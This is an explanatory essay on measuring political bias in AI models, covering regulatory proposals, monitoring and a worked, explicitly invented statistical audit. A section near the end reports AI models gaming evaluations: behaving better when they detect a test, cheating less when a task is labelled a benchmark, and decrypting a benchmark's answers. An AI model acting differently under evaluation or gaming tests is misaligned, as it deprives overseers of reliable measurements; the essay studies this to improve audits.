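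The Commission reasons that AI companies have told users, outright or by implication, that they design their systems to give "the best output possible" within the limits of technology and resources, and that users reasonably believe this. A company that steers its system towards an undisclosed ideological objective therefore deceives them, whatever its motive. Errors caused by the limits of the technology don't count as steering, and a company can avoid liability by disclosing the objective prominently.

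Whether a company has deceived its users depends on what it told them about the model. If one firm sells Model A as a neutral guide to public debates and another sells the identical model as an assistant built by campaigners for assisted dying, both products lean equally towards legalisation, but only the first firm may have deceived anyone. The test is therefore whether the model conforms to the company's own advertising. The law firm Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws* suggests that companies check whether their public statements about accuracy match the objectives their models are designed to optimise.

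A measurement of the model would supply only part of such a case.

| What the Commission would have to show | Where the evidence would come from |
|---|---|
| The company made a claim, outright or implied | Advertising and, for many implied claims, surveys of what users understood |
| The model's outputs depart from the claim | Mirrored prompts, factual tests, stored replies |
| The departure comes from design and not from a technical limit | System prompts and training records |
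| The difference matters to users | Surveys or experiments on what they choose |

*Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) argues that the first row is the weakest, because companies' advertisements differ and slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are puffery, the legal term for boasts that nobody takes literally. The Commission cites a figure that users accept AI answers more than 90% of the time without checking them. Sayyed replies that this shows that people rely on the answers, but doesn't show what they believe about how companies train the models.

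Sayyed also objects that there is no "best output" for advice about a marriage or a draft of a persuasive essay, so the Commission should stick to promises that someone can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. This seems right, because the Commission's earlier AI cases concerned such claims, including how accurately a tool could detect AI-written text. Those cases could be decided with an ordinary answer key, but no key exists for the "best output" when a user asks for a view on assisted dying.

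The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make a related objection in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). Calling an output distorted requires an undistorted one to compare it with, and they argue that none exists. A model trained only to predict text is unsuitable for many useful tasks, and every later step towards a usable assistant involves choices about which replies are better.

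Their main objection is constitutional. They ask readers to imagine a federal agency requiring newspapers to carry a disclaimer whenever it judged that ideology had compromised their accuracy. A later Commission with different politics could use the same power against models' answers on climate science or vaccine safety. They would accept some purely factual disclosures, such as the text of a system prompt. They consider today's benchmarks too flawed to make compulsory, but useful for supporting claims that developers choose to make. That may be the best use of a disposition score in this area. If a company advertises that its model treats both parties alike in 95% of paired requests, others can check the claim by running the same test.

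Critics on different sides found the proposal selective or misdirected. Sayyed points out that its examples of steering all lean the same way politically, and that it exempts some safety refusals without explaining why users would expect them. No test of outputs could show whether an undisclosed objective is ideological or protective. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* denies that correcting a bias makes a system less accurate. The R Street Institute's *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) shares the Commission's concern about a patchwork of state AI laws but opposes federal policing of algorithms' outputs.

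The proposal is in large part about state law. The Federal Trade Commission argues that federal law overrides state laws that would make companies deceive users, and names Colorado's AI act as one that appears to force changes to outputs. Sayyed answers that a company could obey Colorado's act and tell users it is doing so, which would deceive nobody and leave no conflict between the two laws.

The commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. At the end of August the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the document as a proposal with no effective date. A final version wouldn't have the force of law either, so the Commission would have to bring a case against a particular company and persuade a court.

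### Europe's list of propensities

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Developers who sign it assess those models for serious risks and report the results to the EU's AI Office.

The chapter lists propensities to consider alongside a model's capabilities, including discriminatory bias, a tendency to hallucinate, and misalignment with human intent or human values. Some of these can be scored against a correct answer. For hallucination, a reader can look up whether a cited court case exists. There is no correct answer for "human values" where people's values conflict, and the Code doesn't specify a population or panel whose values should count.

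The list doesn't name political leaning. The nearest risk on it is harmful manipulation, and *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) suggests this could include manipulation of politically relevant outputs. A mild leaning on assisted dying probably wouldn't count, unless the model changed many people's minds on the issue by deceiving them.

The Code sets a higher standard for the quality of evaluations than either American text. It requires internal validity (the result is sound within the test), external validity (the result carries over to behaviour outside the test) and reproducibility, which correspond roughly to construct validity, criterion validity and reliability. Much published work would fail the external validity requirement, including the fixed-option authoritarianism questionnaires. The Code also normally requires independent external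 evaluators to take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

The final claim is normative, because the developer has to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. The developer also writes the criteria for "acceptable", and the AI Office can question them.

### China supplies the key

China's national standard for generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. Providers build banks of test questions covering these risks and must reach fixed pass rates. Regulators look at the results when a provider registers a public service.

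| What the test covers | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content is acceptable | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model refuses what it should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| The model answers what it should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

These tests are better designed than many safety benchmarks. A model that refuses everything would pass the second test but fail the third, which includes questions on subjects such as China's political system and history. Most of the benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed had no comparable check on excessive refusal.

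The state has made these questions measurable by deciding which answers are wrong. A provider can then support a claim of conformity with little argument about values, although it still writes the individual questions and interprets the categories. This doesn't settle whether the rule is a good one. The Oversight Board treated models' greater reluctance to criticise restrictive governments, including China's, as a problem, but some of the same refusals could pass under the Chinese standard. Metaxa and Engler cite research in which Chinese models such as DeepSeek refused about a third of prompts on topics sensitive in China. A reader who thinks that rate far too high and an official who thinks it too low can both accept the figure.

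### Watching models every week

All these tests measure a model at one moment, and the model can change the following week. In an article that the Carnegie Endowment published in August 2026 but did not endorse, Metaxa and Engler propose continuous public monitoring. Researchers would put the same questions to many models every day or week, store every reply and look for changes.

Regulators give several reasons why occasional audits miss things. Companies may adjust a model or its system prompt without announcing it. Many answers disappear when the user closes the page, so nobody can find out what a chatbot was telling voters last month. Products built on the same model can behave differently because their filters differ, and memory features increasingly tailor answers to each user.

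Such monitoring is possible. For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily for about four months. Metaxa and Engler's system, AI Watchman, queries models on hundreds of topics each week. In autumn 2025 it recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion while Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication. The rate returned to normal a week later. The Energy Department's yearly re-verification would have had about a 1 in 52 chance of falling in the week of the rise.

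Metaxa and Engler don't claim to know what caused the rise, and chance is a serious possibility. A monitor that checks 300 topics every week makes 15,600 comparisons per model each year. If random variation produces a striking jump once in a thousand comparisons, the monitor will raise about 16 false alarms per model each year, and for a topic like abortion, something in the news will nearly always seem to explain one. A monitor should repeat the questions as soon as it detects a jump, before anyone looks for a cause.

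The other difficulty is cost, because Metaxa and Engler recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times. Asking ten models one question on each of 300 topics, 20 times every week, takes more than three million requests a year in a single language. Metaxa and Engler want AI companies to offer researchers cheaper access, and legislators to protect researchers from lawsuits, since some social media companies took legal action against people who studied them. Even with these changes, querying models through a developer's interface won't show how memory and filters affect the answers an ordinary user gets.

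Monitoring can show how models behave and how their behavior changes over time, even before anyone agrees on a rule. Metaxa and Engler accept that trade-offs such as the one between neutrality and accuracy have no objective answer. They call Trump's order on government AI "misguided and harmful" and doubt that political neutrality always benefits the public. Someone who disagrees with them could still use their records, as long as Metaxa and Engler publish the models' replies as well as the scores.

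The health service could do this for Model A on a small scale. Each week, it could ask 40 questions about assisted dying 20 times each, for a total of 800 requests. If a patient later complained that Model A had pushed her towards one choice in March, the service would have a record of the model's answers to similar questions that month.

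## A worked audit

Suppose the public health service has to decide whether to accept Model A. The contract allows the model to treat the two sides unequally in at most 5% of requests for help on disputed health policies. The auditors ask whether Model A favours a side, and whether it does so more often than the contract allows. They pick 20 policies, including assisted dying, fluoride in tap water and a tax on sugary food, and write ten mirrored pairs of requests on each. A grader model compares the two replies in every pair and marks 6 of the 200 pairs (3%) as unequal. All figures for Model A, its grader and its reviewers are invented, while those from named studies are real.

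### Six unequal pairs in 200

Three per cent is below the limit, but another 200 pairs would probably give a different count. The textbook 95% interval, 3% plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.6% to 5.4%. It works poorly when failures are rare. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated small tests and found that textbook 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. They recommend Bayesian intervals or a formula that Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

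(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of pairs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, the interval runs from 1.4% to 6.4%.

The auditors can't certify that Model A complies, because the interval includes rates above 5%. They can't establish a breach either, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) starts by assuming that a model exceeds the limit and certifies it only if the data rule that out. Under that rule, Model A isn't certified. If the health service had to prove a breach, Model A would pass on the same six pairs. The contract should state who has the burden of proof before anyone runs the test.

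A score of 3% would be enough to certify the model if it came from about 460 independent pairs. Even no failures in 200 pairs would leave some doubt about Model A. The textbook confidence interval would have zero width, but a model that fails 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 200.

### Ten pairs on the same policy

The 200 pairs aren't independent. If Model A writes a weak speech for keeping the ban on assisted dying, it will probably write a weak letter for keeping it too. The discount for related models in a latent trait study also applies here. With ten pairs per policy and a correlation of 0.3 between pairs on the same policy, the 200 pairs carry as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or about 54, independent pairs. The interval then runs from about 0.7% to 11.5%.

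Six failures are too few to estimate that correlation, so the auditors use estimates from similar designs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, analysed a mathematics test that sets each problem in ten languages. Allowing for the repetition made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. For a reading test with many questions per passage, the factor was 3.05. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, asked each question in six wordings and found that the overlap among them multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Companies' political tests have the same structure. At a correlation of 0.3, Anthropic's 1,350 pairs on 150 topics would be equivalent to about 400 independent pairs, and OpenAI's 500 questions on 100 topics to about 230 independent questions.

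Writing more pairs on the same policies hardly helps. A thousand pairs on these 20 policies would give about as much information as 64 independent pairs, and no number of pairs on them would give more than 67 independent pairs would. Pairs on new policies would add much more, but the auditors may struggle to find hundreds of disputed health policies. The contract could instead list the 20 policies it covers. The auditors would then have to generalise only to other requests on those policies, so the first interval would be about right. With 23 pairs per policy, they could certify a model that scored 3%.

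Four of Model A's six failures are among its 10 pairs on assisted dying. The interval for its failure rate on that subject is very wide, from 17% to 69%, but even the lower end is well above 5%. Picking out the worst of 20 policies after the test exaggerates such findings. Still, if every pair had the same 3% chance of failing, at least one policy would have four or more failures in only about three audits in 1,000.

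Five of the six failures hurt the side that wants to keep the current law. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 22% of the time, so the auditors can't yet conclude that Model A's drafting favours change.

### How far to trust the grader

Some or all of the six failures may be grading errors. If the grader wrongly flags 5% of equal pairs, a model that treated both sides alike in all 200 pairs would still get about ten flags on average, and six or more in 94% of audits. Grader error alone could therefore explain the entire 3% failure rate.

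A grader can also miss unequal pairs. If f is the share of equal pairs that it wrongly flags and h is the share of unequal pairs that it catches, then

real rate = (flagged share − f) / (h − f)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which statisticians introduced in 1978 for imperfect medical tests.

| Grader | f | h | Real rate implied by 6 flags in 200 |
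|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0% | 100% | 3% |
| Flags too many pairs | 5% | 90% | Below zero, so no sign of unequal treatment |
| Misses half the unequal pairs | 0% | 50% | 6% |

So the same six flags could come from a faultless model or from one that breaks the limit. Without the correction, intervals can be badly wrong. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), some graders were so biased that uncorrected 90% intervals missed the true rate in all 1,000 trials.

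Feng and colleagues adjust the pass mark instead of the score. With the grader in the second row, a model exactly at the 5% limit would have 9.25% of its pairs flagged (5% + 85% × 5%). They then lower the mark to allow for chance in the test and for uncertainty about f and h. Suppose the auditors estimated f from 100 equal pairs and h from 20 unequal ones. For 200 independent pairs, the pass mark would be 4.4%, and Model A would pass with 3%. But if the 200 pairs carry only as much information as 54 independent ones, the mark falls to 1.9% and Model A doesn't pass. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that such corrections also become unstable when the set of human-marked pairs is small or unrepresentative.

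Both corrections work only if somebody knows which pairs are really equal. Lee and colleagues treat the human verdict as the truth and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. Anthropic found that people don't always agree on mirrored prompts.

Suppose two reviewers mark the same 100 trial pairs, of which the grader flagged ten. The first reviewer finds four unequal pairs, all of which the grader flagged. The second finds twelve, including all ten that the grader flagged. By the first reviewer's standard, the grader wrongly flags 6% of equal pairs, so Model A's six flags are not evidence of unequal treatment. By the second reviewer's standard, the grader never flags an equal pair but misses two of the twelve unequal ones, so Model A's real rate of unequal treatment is about 3.6%. Marking more pairs wouldn't show which reviewer is right, because they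 disagree about how much difference in tone makes two speeches unequal. The auditors should report the result under both standards.

Both reviewers should also read the six flagged pairs and a random sample of the other 194. If they read 60 of the 194 and found no unequal pairs, the grader could still have missed about seven.

### Four more results, two of which conflict

The auditors also apply the other four methods to the same 20 policies.

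| Method | Result for Model A |
|---|---|
| Latent trait model | On a balanced agree-or-disagree questionnaire, its position is closest to changing the law on 16 of the 20 policies |
| Ranking | Second of five bidders' models in favouring change, but too close to the first and third to separate |
| Comparison with a population | People who want change give its explanations an average approval of 0.68, and people who don't give them 0.66 |
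| Expert judgement | Nine of twelve reviewers find its explanations fair, and the three who don't all oppose assisted dying |

The questionnaire suggests a strong leaning towards change, while the approval ratings suggest almost perfect balance. An auditor who wanted a single score could convert both results to percentages, with 50% as balance, and average them. The questionnaire would give 80% and the approval ratings 51%, for an average of about 65%, which looks like a moderate leaning even though neither method found one.

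The two formats may record different behaviour, as two ways of asking about a tax did in Alexander and Kling's water survey. In politics, this may be because forcing a model to agree or disagree with short statements brings out tendencies that it compensates for in realistic conversations, as a comment on *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias* suggests.

To test this explanation, the auditors give Model A the questionnaire statements again and ask for free-text replies. It takes no side in 70% of replies, favours change in 24% and opposes it in 6%. When it does take a side, it favours change four times out of five, as on the questionnaire. Both original results hold, and the report can state them together: "Model A usually favours changing the law when it has to choose, but people on both sides approve about equally of how it explains a dispute."

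The buyer's plans for Model A determine which result matters more. Approval ratings are more relevant if patients will ask it to explain policies, and the questionnaire is more relevant if staff want it to pick one of several fixed options. If the free-text test had not explained the conflict, the auditors should have reported both results and called the conflict unresolved. Neither result can change the verdict on the contract, which specifies equal treatment of requests for help. Before the auditors see any results, they should decide which method tests that rule, because otherwise a vendor could argue for whichever method favours its model.

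### What each method needs for each claim

Each cell below gives the assumptions the method needs, in addition to the scores, to support that kind of claim about Model A. Mirrored prompts are a type of consistency check, but they have their own row because they need a different assumption.

| Method | Descriptive | Comparative | Conformity | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks | The answers should stand in the tested relation from every reasonable standpoint | Both models answer equally often, or the auditors report refusals separately | The rule requires this kind of consistency | This kind of inconsistency is a fault |
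| Mirrored prompts | The two requests differ only in the side they favour | Both models face the same pairs, grader and settings | The rule names the topics and the tolerable failure rate | Both sides deserve equal treatment on these topics |
| Latent trait models | One trait, and not response bias, explains the answers | The statements work the same way for both models | The rule fixes the statements and the scale in advance | Some range of the scale is the right one |
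| Ranking | Readers know which models are in the pool | The judges all judge the same quality | The rule names a rival or an earlier version as the standard | One end of the ranking, or its middle, is best |
| Comparison with a population | The survey represents the named population | The gap between the models exceeds the survey's error | The rule names the population, the date and the permitted distance | The model ought to match these people or win their approval |
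| Expert judgement | The question lies within the experts' knowledge | The same experts rate both models without knowing which is which | The contract appoints the experts | The buyer ought to defer to these experts |

Every premise in the last column is a value judgement, including the preference for a politically moderate model. *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out that moderate opinions are political positions too.

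### Models that recognise a test

The audit predicts how Model A will respond to patients only if the model responds to auditors in the same way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that internal signals in all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of real use.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real tasks. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was true and in the other when it was false.

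An experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits that pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line identifying the task as part of a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same line reduced Fable 5.1's cheating only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative.

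Model A could easily infer the purpose of a request for a speech about assisted dying, and might then respond more carefully to auditors than to patients. The auditors can reduce this risk by basing their pairs on real requests that patients have agreed to share. They can also run every pair again with a line stating the purpose of the test. If unequal pairs then become much rarer, the ordinary score depends partly on whether the model has inferred that purpose.

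Developers don't always report how large this effect is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 links awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. The card gives little or no indication of how those choices changed. Anthropic was more cautious with Claude Haiku 4.5, which often said it was being tested. According to a passage from that model's system card, quoted by Willison (2025), the company withheld the full results of one set of tests because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour. An auditor with similar doubts should do the same, or at least report those doubts alongside the score.

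Developers can also train a model to pass a known test. Anthropic publishes its mirrored prompts and grading instructions, and it trains Claude to be even-handed. Buyers want models trained to be fair, but such a model may be fair mainly on requests that resemble the published ones. Kaplan describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat prompts made a badly behaved model look good in chat tests, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent.

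Models sometimes find published tests without a developer's help. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised a web search test and decrypted its answers. Mirrored pairs have no answer key, but the health service should still keep its pairs secret and write new ones for each audit. It can run some published pairs of similar difficulty alongside them. A much better score on the published pairs would suggest that the model was trained to do well on them.

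### The version and settings that patients get

Even a sound result can go out of date. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university, then repeated the audit a year later. By then, providers had retired two of the four original models and withdrawn a third from the interface that Facchini used. The fourth was still available under the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities was only about four fifths its original size. The direction of the bias was stable, since all the models favoured those founders in every round. But under a contract with a 5% limit, whether a model complies depends on the size of the bias.

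The providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models in one study were no longer available about two months after the researchers tested them.

A product can also change while its name and underlying model appear to stay the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how far Grok 4 endorsed a piece of racial pseudo-science. On the website, its scores ranged from 10 to 92 in October 2025, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, with no documented version change. Through the developer interface, the average was 24.8 both times. An auditor who used only that interface would have missed the change and underestimated the endorsement that website users saw both times. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) also found large differences between the chat and developer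 interfaces of the same OpenAI model.

Some settings matter as much as the model version. Kaplan trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then asked whether the model would seek more resources or power than its task needed. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model answered about as well as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often than that copy. If the health service switches Model A's reasoning off to save money, an audit run with reasoning on may be a poor guide to the answers patients will get.

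The grader can change between audits too. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), a newer version of a GPT grader was stricter than the old one. Switching versions changed 27% of the top-30% selections, compared with 18% when the same version ran twice. The auditors should therefore re-mark the first audit's stored replies with the second audit's grader before comparing the two audits.

Facchini recommends attaching a version record to every reply and repeating the audit whenever the model changes, not on a fixed date. But a provider may not announce a change, so the health service still needs its own weekly checks. These will miss small shifts. With 30 questions in six wordings each, the smallest change Kaplan's method could reliably detect was about 3 to 11 percentage points, so a similar check might miss a doubling of Model A's rate of unequal treatment from 3% to 6%.

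### The finding

The auditors' finding, invented like the rest of the audit, could read:

> The test does not show whether Model A meets the 5% limit. The grader marked 6 of 200 pairs as unequal (3%). The 95% interval is 0.7% to 11.5%, which accounts for there being ten pairs per policy but not for grader error. Our two reviewers disagree about what counts as unequal. The estimated rate is about 3.6% under one reviewer's standard, while under the other's there is no detectable unequal treatment. Four of the six flagged pairs concern assisted dying. We tested the version of 2 November 2026 through the service's own website, with its system prompt and with reasoning on, and the finding applies only to that setup.

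The health service could then stop Model A from drafting speeches and letters about assisted dying until the vendor corrects the problem. It could also order more pairs on the other 19 policies before deciding whether to accept the model.
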